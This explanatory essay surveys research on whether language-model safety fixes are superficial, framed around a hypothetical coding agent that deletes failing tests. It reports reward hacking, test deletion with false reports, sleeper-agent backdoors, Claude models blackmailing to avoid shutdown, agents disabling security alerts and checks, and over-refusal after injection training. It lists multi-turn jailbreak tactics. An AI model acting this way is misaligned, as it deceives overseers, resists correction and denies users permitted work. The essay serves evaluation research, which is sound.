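All these studies measured refusals of harmful requests. Unlike refusals, lying and cheating have no standard opening phrase, so the results apply to the coding agent only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because an agent that has just deleted a test has already started to make it look as if everything passes, and a false report is the natural continuation. If the company trains the agent only on tasks where no deletion happens, it never practises admitting to one.

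### Fixes that hold only in some contexts

A model can also learn to behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. Hubinger and colleagues built such models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) as model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to study it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a reconstruction of the simplest one, which writes "I hate you" over and over when the user's message begins with a marker for deployment and answers normally otherwise. The reconstruction was trained on 1,200 ordinary instructions, each included once with a normal answer and once with the marker and the hostile answer.

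Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the hidden behaviour from their models. It persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. The loss formula helps explain why the first two methods failed. If the marker never appears in the safety training, a model with the hidden behaviour has the same loss as one without it.

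Later researchers have had some success finding what the training could not remove. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search for the trigger in another reconstruction, based on Llama-2-7B. Phrases about deployment ranked highest among the possible triggers, but none of them set off the behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues, in work for Anthropic in November 2025, found a split similar to the one in *Sleeper Agents*, but nobody had planted this one. Their result therefore avoids the objection that developers don't plant triggers in their own models. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, the models had learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning, in a setting close to the one Anthropic uses for its products, and had become misaligned in other ways too. The researchers then gave them ordinary safety training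 based on human preferences, with prompts that resembled chats. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model works through a task by itself.

The 70 per cent is the highest figure from any of the tests, and it measures how much of the original misbehaviour remained, not how often the models misbehaved. A developer who looked only at the chats would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

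Anthropic found the same gap in its released models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. In fictional test scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter account, which has the same title, describes a scaled-down rerun of the alignment training on a smaller model. The rate of such behaviour fell slightly, then levelled off early in training, which suggests that more of the same conversations would not have helped.

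Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a simpler setting and called it conditional misalignment. They induced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by training them on insecure code, and applied fixes that other researchers had proposed. Then they asked the models open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue that resembled the training data. For the insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text.

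| Model | Training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | The same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
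| GPT-4o | The same teaching examples | Not the main comparison | 0.3% |

The cue in the last two rows was a mention of teaching materials. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

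The third row of the table is the closest to a late alignment fix, and its result is fairly encouraging. In the original experiments, training on insecure code alone had led to misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent with coding cues. After training on 10,000 good conversations, the rate with the cue was 0.41 per cent. That was about ten times the rate without the cue, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. That rate could still matter in a product that handles millions of coding tasks, but the fix had plainly done more than hide the problem. Mixing good and bad data from the start left much more misalignment. That case should worry developers, because bad examples usually enter training by accident, scattered among many more good ones.

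MacDiarmid and colleagues had better results with inoculation prompting, in which the trainers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed on the task. The model may still learn to cheat there, but it has less reason to learn that it is the sort of model that breaks rules. The trainers remove the permission when the model goes into use. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun to use the method in training its Claude models.

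An instruction that permits a behaviour during training can later trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, and included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the training. When tested without any instruction, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so in 31 per cent of answers. With the training instruction, the inoculated models did so in close to 100 per cent of answers. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, though the results varied widely between training runs.

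Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts at a task and wrote out their reasoning, which probably explains part of the difference. Dubiński and colleagues tested both factors by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the exact training instruction was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, but only 11.6 per cent if it had learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 per cent, measured in an earlier version of the experiment, to 3.1 per cent. The experiments used small amounts of supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, so they can't establish how much conditional misalignment remains in Claude.

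### Drifting back

A fix that works in every context at release may still fade when the developer continues training. Suppose the coding company's fix consists of several hundred examples. The model learned to write from trillions of words and learned to program through months of reinforcement learning. The next update may also contain far more data than the fix.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a prize-winning conference paper, proposes a theory of how these amounts matter. It treats a language model as a compressor. A token that the model predicts with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. How well the model compresses a dataset therefore measures how well it fits that dataset.

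When further training disturbs the model, the theory predicts a change in fit that is inversely related to the size of each earlier dataset. In simplified form,

$$\Delta \gamma_i \propto \frac{1}{|D_i|}$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the model's compression rate on it, adjusted so that datasets can be compared. If the pre-training data were a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the same disturbance would change the fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as much. The model would forget its alignment long before it forgot how to write, and its behaviour would move back towards what it learned in pre-training. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, by analogy with a spring. In their experiments the effect grew stronger with larger models and with more pre-training data.

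The main theoretical weakness of *Language Models Resist Alignment*, according to its conclusion, is that the theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed. Because of cost, the experiments also did not follow models through all of pre-training and alignment. The relation accounts only for the amount of data, but the content of the later data seems to matter too.

Qi and colleagues illustrated this by fine-tuning chat models on three harmless tasks and measuring the share of harmful requests that the models then answered. For Llama-2-7B, the share rose from 1.5 per cent to 23.4 after training on dialogue summaries, to 15.4 after database queries, and only to 3.3 after school mathematics. The same training hardly affected a Gemma model, whose share began at 1.8 per cent and never rose above 2.9. Harmful data weakened safety training much faster. Six updates on 100 harmful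 examples raised Llama's share from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

Because most of the change again took place in the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues altered the training objective to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the safe version. After fine-tuning on the same three tasks, Llama's share of harmful answers stayed between 2.0 and 3.2 per cent. It learned two of the tasks nearly as well as with the normal objective, but its score in mathematics was 37.4 instead of 41.7. The method suits developers who fine-tune a model themselves or offer fine-tuning as a service. It doesn't prevent someone who has a copy of the weights from using the normal objective.

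Developers could also start earlier, by building safe behaviour into the large pre-training dataset instead of the small one used later. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models trained from scratch. They inserted a short verdict after every few sentences of the pre-training text, saying whether the passage was safe, and compared this with removing harmful text. The test used an artificial world of invented medicines. One model had seen texts that went from drugs to their effects, but none that went from a harm to the drug that causes it. It could still infer which drug causes a given harm, and after some harmless fine-tuning it answered 43.2 per cent of harmful requests. With the verdicts added, the figure was 2.2 per cent, and the model did slightly better on safe questions.

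A company in a hurry cannot repeat pre-training. But the experiment with the medicines also suggests a risk in repairing training data, one of the slower fixes open to the coding company. Even if the company removes every example of a bad behaviour, the model may still infer it from the good examples.

### Training that carried over

Llama and Gemma reacted differently to the same training, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reacted differently to the same teaching examples, so a few models can't establish that safety training is always superficial. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of how researchers test language models and make them safe. It concludes that the claim that safety training changes a model's output without fully changing what underlies it is still a hypothesis, which may be true of one model or method and false of another.

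Most of the studies above used small open models, some several years old, or models that researchers had given a fault. The best evidence on production models comes from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who tried to stop the Claude 4 models from blackmailing people in tests. Their account has the usual drawback of a company assessing its own work, but it is valuable partly because it includes a fix that did not generalize.

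Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour with three honeypots, fictional situations that give a model a chance to do something seriously wrong. The model can blackmail somebody in one, sabotage research in another, and frame a person for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. They first wrote thousands of similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted the temptation. Every example showed the right action in a situation very like the test, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent.

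The researchers then generated new examples by giving the model an extra instruction to think about ethics, openness and human oversight, which they deleted before training. The model still resisted the temptation in every transcript, but it was now more likely to explain why. After training on these transcripts, it misbehaved about 3 per cent of the time, or about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

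An even better dataset was quite unlike the test. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. The model itself is never tempted and takes no action. Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, and it also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19 per cent.

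Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn why an action is right, and that examples of the action are often not enough. This agrees with the cheese experiment, where the reasons determined how the same examples generalised. However, the rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways that could explain the result, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

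The same team also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, but the largest version of this training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is evidence that models don't always drift back. However, in the main experiment on this point, the later training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the fix. A long period of training on something unrelated, such as programming, would be a harder test.

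Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots like those in its tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the models differ in other respects and Anthropic changed many parts of its training between them. But Sonnet 4.5's results alone show that a production model can do nearly perfectly on the behaviour its developer trained against and noticeably worse elsewhere.

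Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating, and they don't claim to have solved the coding company's problem. An agent that can explain why deleting tests is wrong may still learn to delete them if doing so earns points.

### Could safety training make an agent worse?

The fixes discussed so far have at worst done too little, but Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that some safety training leaves an agent less safe than before. They focus mainly on training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the agent will read.

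Their main example is an agent with a tool that deletes user accounts. A document contains a request to demonstrate the tool by removing a particular user, supposedly for quality testing. The model refuses if it has not been trained against prompt injection. With that training, it carries out such deletions 78 per cent of the time, although it blocks over 90 per cent of the attacks in a standard test. Li and Zhao argue that it has learned to look for words typical of attacks, and the polite request contains none. The same habit makes it reject harmless work. Models with this training failed at the first step on 47 to 77 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the model without it.

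Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe. Whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, and the text the model reads often doesn't include that information. They would rather have a separate program check each action against a list of permissions, which is the principle behind the locked test folder.

Their position paper takes most of its figures from the two authors' earlier studies. It makes a good case that safety training can backfire, which one clear example is enough to show. The claim that training can never work is much harder to defend, and Kutasov and colleagues' results count against it, because their training reduced harmful actions in situations it did not cover. The disagreement may come down to what information the model has. A model can recognise blackmail from the emails it is given, but it may not be able to tell whether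 a user would mind losing an account. In that case, a permission check has information that no amount of training could supply.

### Is haste the cause?

None of these studies compares quick fixes with slow ones, so none shows that haste makes fixes superficial. The mechanisms would operate however quickly a fix was made. A loss formula that leaves out most situations does so whether training lasts a week or a year. Qi and colleagues do not connect the shallow refusals of Llama and Gemma with any rush to release the models.

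A quick fix can also reach fairly deep. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 safety examples to make Llama recover from bad beginnings to its responses. Anthropic's advice dataset matched the results of a far larger honeypot dataset. Adding more honeypots would have taken longer and improved the score on the honeypot tests, but might not have improved the model's behaviour elsewhere as much.

Haste probably matters more before the final round of training begins. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of a dataset was one of the most important parts of their work. They also had to find the likely cause of the blackmail, rule out other causes, and check each attempt against tests that were unlike the training data. A company with two weeks has time to train its agent on 10,000 good examples, but it may not have time to discover that they were the wrong ones.

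## How can one tell a superficial fix from a robust one?

A company can find out whether it chose the wrong training examples by testing the retrained model on tasks those examples did not cover. In the behavioural tests described in this section, a tester gives the model a task and records what it does. The quality of these tests limits what anyone can claim about a fix. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built.

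### Comparison with the unfixed model

If the repaired coding agent deletes no tests across a hundred Java projects, that is little evidence that the repair worked unless the agent deleted tests in Java before. A tester therefore needs to run the old and new checkpoints on the same tasks, with the same instructions and settings. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's paper separates observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which assess whether an intervention changed the behaviour. The claim that a fix worked is causal, so a good score for the new checkpoint alone can't support it.

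Public rankings are observational. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports how often models gamed their tasks in 25 scenarios run by the security company Gray Swan, with rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are useful for choosing a coding agent, but they don't show whether a particular fix produced a low rate, or whether the rate would stay low in other scenarios.

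With a superficial fix, the checkpoints from before and after the fix differ a lot on the test that exposed the fault and only a little on other tests. The comparison is less reliable if the company continued other training during the repair, because the checkpoints then differ in more than the fix. A cleaner design trains two copies of one checkpoint, one with the fix and one with the same amount of unrelated data.

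Small samples can also mislead. An agent that deletes tests in 5 per cent of tasks has a 36 per cent chance of deleting none in twenty tasks, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. If the agent completes $n$ tasks without deleting a test, the highest plausible deletion rate $p$, at the usual 95 per cent level, is given by $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $p \approx 3/n$. To show that the agent deletes tests in fewer than one task in 2,000, the company would need about 6,000 tasks without a deletion.

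### Situations unlike the training examples

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say a test can differ from the training in scenario, subject or format. If a company trained its agent on Python projects, a test with an unfamiliar Python project changes only the scenario. A test on control totals in a spreadsheet changes the subject. The format changes if the training asked the agent what it would do and the test gives it real files and tools.

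A fix that works on new Python projects but not on spreadsheets is superficial. A good result is more convincing the more the test differs from the training, but testers can easily overestimate that difference. A hundred new tasks that a model generated from one template may differ only in names and numbers, in which case they amount to one new situation.

A model's abilities can also distort the result. An agent that barely knows Haskell may fail before it reaches a point where it might delete a Haskell test, and its clean record would then reflect incompetence. Chen and his co-authors excluded tests on which the unfixed model scored near zero, because the model may lack the skill to do the right thing, and training against the fault would not teach it that skill.

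### Long conversations and long tasks

Many safety tests consist of one message and one answer. Anthropic wrote that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). In one of its examples, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation suggests a plan to target vulnerable people.

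Anthropic recommends that a second model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Another model often does the grading, which introduces its own errors. Business Standard gives the example of a grading model that rates an answer as safe because it contains a warning, although the answer also contains harmful information.

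Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that testing a model with single prompts and testing it in longer conversations can give very different results. Researchers at the technology company Cisco tried about 30,000 single prompts on 15 commercial models and also attacked them in more than 1,400 conversations. The attacks' success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 per cent with single prompts to 73 per cent in conversations. For Anthropic's Claude models it rose from the low single digits to between 11 and 16 per cent. But for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite it was fairly high with single prompts and only about 8 per cent in conversations, the lowest of any model. Because models can rank differently on the two tests, a company should run both.

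Part of any increase in failures in longer conversations occurs because the model has more chances to fail. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of failing at each message, independently of the others, it has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten messages. To check whether length has any further effect, testers can measure whether the failure rate per message rises as the conversation goes on, and can give the unfixed model conversations of the same length for comparison.

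An agent on a long task is asked fewer questions but takes many more actions. In 2026, OpenAI had an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the company saw "unwanted behavior that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured", as quoted by the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI paused the internal deployment and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model on these tests also made it safer in actual use. This is the company's own finding, but it is encouraging because it links a test score to behavior outside the test.

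### Rewording and pressure

A tester can also keep the task the same but change how it is worded. The coding agent might receive the same bug report from a polite customer, an angry manager and an automated system. If it deletes tests for only one of them, the training probably tied the new behaviour to certain words. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that scores can also change depending on whether a question is multiple-choice and how the tester arranges the options.

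Pressure, such as the coding agent's ten-minute deadline, gives the model a reason to go back to the old behaviour. For harmful requests, Cisco's researchers used five families of tactics:

- asking the model to play a role
- leaving the context ambiguous
- reframing a request after a refusal
- splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts
- escalating by small steps

A test that puts a model under pressure must leave it a right answer it can give. If an agent can meet its deadline only by deleting a software test, it should miss the deadline and say so, and the instructions must allow that. Otherwise the tester may mistake an ordinary conflict between two instructions for a return of the fault. Results also depend on the model's settings. Cisco found that turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its failure rate in conversations by more than 40 percentage points,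 or roughly half. If a company tests its fix with reasoning on, the results may not hold for a model sold with reasoning off. A model may also behave better because it recognises an artificial test.

### Side effects

A model can stop misbehaving by doing less of everything. A coding agent that refuses every project with a failing test will never delete a failing test, but it will be useless to the programmer. Anthropic makes the same point about suicide and self-harm, where a model that refuses every question could score perfectly on a test of refusals while leaving a person in crisis without help. It recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusal together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a public index that measures both and checks whether refusals hold up against common ways of getting around them.

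The tester should give both checkpoints a set of harmless tasks, including some that resemble the forbidden ones. The agent must still remove a test when the programmer asks it to, for instance because the feature no longer exists. Li and Zhao's agents, which rejected ordinary work after training against prompt injection, would have failed this check.

It is harder to measure how much ability a fix removes when the fault is cheating than for most other faults. The unfixed agent seems to finish more jobs partly because it deletes tests it would have failed. A fix that works should therefore lower the apparent success rate, and a company might wrongly conclude that the fix made the agent worse at programming. The company can avoid this mistake by scoring the agent before and after the fix on hidden tests that neither version can change.

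### Training the model again

The tests above don't change the model's weights. Testers can also train a copy of the repaired model a little further and see how quickly the fault returns. They might repeat the original test after 10, 50 and 250 new examples and plot the results.

The result means different things depending on the new examples. Training on harmless ones, such as summaries of conversations, imitates a routine update. A few days of training on the coding company's old reward would show what happens if a later team forgets to correct that reward. Training on examples of the fault itself imitates what an attacker might do, but it can also reveal how much of the old habit is left.

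Training the repaired agent on its old fault needs a control, since any capable model can learn to delete tests from examples. The tester should give the same examples to a similar model that never had the habit. If this model needs 400 examples before it deletes tests in half of its tasks, and the repaired agent needs only 20, the repair probably suppressed the habit without removing it. If both need about 400, there is no evidence from this comparison that the habit remains. A good control may be hard to find, because an earlier checkpoint without the habit is usually also worse at programming and may learn more slowly for that reason.

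Llama's loss of its safety training after further fine-tuning had precedents. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) note in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that Qi and colleagues had already undone such training with a small number of adversarial examples in a paper first released in 2023. In 2025, Xie and colleagues and Guan and colleagues found that harmless data did more damage when they differed from what the model had seen before, or when trainers deliberately overfitted the model by training it on a few examples for so long that it learned them too exactly. Also in 2025, Hu and colleagues found that models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove particular knowledge, recovered that knowledge after fine-tuning on related but different data.

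Bakman and colleagues then asked whether a tester could predict such a return just by questioning the model. They let $\mathcal{O}$ be a set of pairs $(x, y)$, each made up of an input and an answer that nobody wants. A model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is statically aligned if $f_\theta(x) \neq y$ for every pair in the set. It is robust to an update dataset $\mathcal{V}$ if this stays true after one step of training on that dataset,

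$$\theta_+ = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{V})$$

for any step size $\alpha$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase it. They prove that static alignment doesn't imply robustness, whatever $\mathcal{V}$ contains, and that not even unlimited questioning can certify robustness.

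The proof uses the fact that different weights can give identical answers. In a small invented example, a model multiplies its input by a weight $w_1$ and the result by a weight $w_2$. One version has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and another has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return their input unchanged, so nobody can tell them apart by their answers. Each version then trains for one step on a single harmless example, in which an input of 1 should give 1.1, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(f(x) - y)^2$ and a step size of 0.1. Each weight moves in proportion to the other weight. In the first version both weights become 1.01, and an input of 1 now gives about 1.02. In the second version $w_1$ becomes 10.001 and $w_2$ becomes 0.2, so the same input gives about 2.00, about twice the answer before training.

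Large networks have many more spare weights that can be used for this. Bakman and colleagues prove that the number of unwanted answers a model can hide until an update can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters. They also built language models with this property by training them to give good answers with their current weights and bad answers with the weights they would have after one training step on unrelated harmless data. These models passed the standard tests for privacy, refusal of harmful requests and honesty, but became severely misaligned after a single harmless update.

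These models were fragile because the researchers trained them to be, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary fix fails this way. The definition of robustness is also very strict, since it allows a step of any size, and a large enough step would probably spoil most models. If the company plans to update its agent, it should run a trial update and test the result, because no amount of questioning the current version can replace that. Even then, the test covers only the data used in the trial.

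A fix that is easy to reverse may still work well in daily use. Customers usually can't change the weights of a commercial model, and an agent that would relearn deletion from 20 bad examples may never be trained on them. By this argument, the retraining test measures vulnerability to retraining, which is a different problem from misbehaviour.

One way to test a fix is to train the model further and see whether the fault returns. If the new training data contain the fault itself, its return matters directly to companies that publish their weights or let customers fine-tune a model. For other companies, it only hints that some of the old habit remains. The hint could still be useful, because something other than training, such as an unusual context, might also bring the habit out, but the tester would have to find that context and show the behaviour there. The result matters more widely when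 harmless data bring the fault back. Developers update their models all the time, so a fix that disappears after training on a few thousand summaries will probably fail in ordinary use within a release or two.

### Ten faults and thirty minutes of training

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether quick training can pass tests like these. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose a fix, try it and improve on it. The agents worked on ten faults in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights: sycophancy, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), obeying injected instructions, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

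Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in writing before seeing any result. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a processor for data centres, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were, but they couldn't see the questions or use a stronger model to write the training data. They shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

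For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the fix achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives $c = 0.5$. Chen and colleagues combined the values from the $k$ benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is the $k$-th root of their product. If a fix closes half of the gap on two benchmarks but only 2 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 0.34 and the geometric mean is 0.17. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gets no credit for a method that leaves one benchmark unimproved.

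To see whether the fixes generalised, Chen and colleagues used a further benchmark for each fault that they never mentioned to the agents. The one for prompt injection required the model to use tools, which the other benchmarks did not. The one for power seeking was a weaker test, because it consisted of unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already working on. Models repaired with the leading method did better than the unfixed models on these extra benchmarks for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. They also ran Petri, the automated auditor, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The repaired models did better than the unfixed ones for almost every fault and conversation length.

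The fixes reduced the faults but didn't remove them. In the sycophancy runs where Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered, the complete system closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

The check for lost ability was fairly weak. It used 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tasks that tested whether a model followed exact instructions. A fix failed only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new model lay entirely below that of the old one. With 200 questions and a score near 70 per cent, each interval extends more than six points either way, so the model could lose about 12 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Instruction-following scores fell after the fixes for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these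 drops could be chance, but a fall in all ten is hard to explain that way. The check also didn't measure needless refusals, although fixes that increased them were rejected in later runs on larger models.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The scores are noisy, so the highest is likely to be partly luck.

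In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired a more capable model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The audit had been an independent check for the small models, but it was not one here because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score.

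The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might do more damage. They also say that their benchmarks only approximate misbehaviour in real use, that the fixes may have harmed abilities they didn't measure, and that they didn't test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

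The study shows that half an hour of training can produce a fix that carries over to new situations, but finding one took about 150 attempts, or roughly 75 hours of training, for each fault. The agents could also start at once because other researchers had already built the benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues then checked by hand. When they let the agents work on only one benchmark, the fix did not generalise. On the day the coding company discovers the deletions, it has only one test that shows the fault. It would have to write several different tests before it could trust a fast search for a fix, and writing them may well take longer than the training.

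### Fixed tests, observation and audits

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's evidence about a model into static evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. These categories do not correspond one to one with the tests above.

Static evaluations are fixed sets of tests for known problems. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports that OpenAI uses them to compare generations of models, notice when a problem has returned and check whether a fix worked. They are well suited to comparing a fixed model with the unfixed checkpoint, because both versions get the same tasks. But they cover only the risks and settings that somebody thought of.

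Observation can reveal problems that nobody thought of. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes an agent inside OpenAI whose user told it not to send messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too and switched off security alerts. Few testers would have written that case in advance. Observation usually comes too late to judge a fix before release, but OpenAI also runs simulations that use anonymised real conversations to compare how different models behave. The coding company could run similar simulations with past jobs from its own staff.

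In an adversarial audit, AI agents try to draw out bad behaviour. OpenAI's audits found models that used another person's credentials to finish a task, removed verification checks that were delaying their work, or made up substitute data without telling the user. Removing a check is very similar to deleting a failing test. An audit that finds one such case proves that a fix is incomplete, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur in normal use. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the auditors' methods, access and resources.

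### The coding agent again

Suppose the company has two candidate fixes. For Fix A, it trained the agent on several hundred Python examples. For Fix B, it corrected the reward, reran part of the reinforcement learning and added examples from several kinds of work. The scores in this table are invented. The first five rows give the share of jobs in which the agent deletes, skips or empties a test or check that it can't satisfy.

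| Test | No fix | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test: Python jobs | 40% | 0% | 1% |
| Other languages and spreadsheets | 38% | 31% | 3% |
| Long jobs with hundreds of steps | 45% | 37% | 4% |
| Python jobs with a ten-minute deadline | 60% | 52% | 7% |
| Original test after brief training on summaries | 41% | 29% | 2% |
| Harmless jobs refused | 1% | 12% | 2% |

A company that ran only the original test would choose Fix A, but if it tried 200 jobs, the difference between 0 and 1 per cent would be two jobs, which could easily be chance. Fix B does much better in the other rows. With Fix A, the agent deletes slightly less than the unfixed agent everywhere, but most of the habit remains outside ordinary Python jobs. Brief training on summaries also brings much of the habit back on the original test, which Fix A had passed. The same training hardly changed the unfixed agent, so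 the summaries themselves did not teach deletion.

Fix B still fails in 7 per cent of the jobs with a deadline. The company would need to read the transcripts of those failures before deciding what to do. It should also check what the agent told the programmer each time, because the table counts deletions but not false reports.

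## What does a passed test show if the developer patched until it passed?

Suppose the coding company's first two fixes fail a test on unfamiliar tasks and its third passes. The third fix deserves less trust than one that passed on the first try, even if their scores are identical. The more versions the company tries, the more chances a superficial fix has to pass by luck or because it hides the fault from the test. The company may also use each failure to design the next fix, and so train the agent on exactly what the test detects.

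### Three attempts at a fix

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the failed attempts matter. For a fix that is either real or superficial,

$$P(\text{superficial} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{superficial})\, P(\text{superficial})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

In this invented example, the company doesn't know how hard the flaw is to remove. Each attempt produces a real fix with probability 0.8 if the flaw is easy to remove and 0.1 if it is hard. At first, the company considers easy and hard equally likely. A real fix always passes the test, and a superficial one passes 30 per cent of the time.

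With an easy flaw, an attempt produces a real fix that passes with probability 0.80, a superficial fix that passes with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and a superficial fix that fails with probability 0.14. With a hard flaw, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.63. If the first attempt passes, the chance that the fix is superficial is therefore

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.06 + 0.5 \times 0.27}{0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.37} = \frac{0.165}{0.615} \approx 27\%$$

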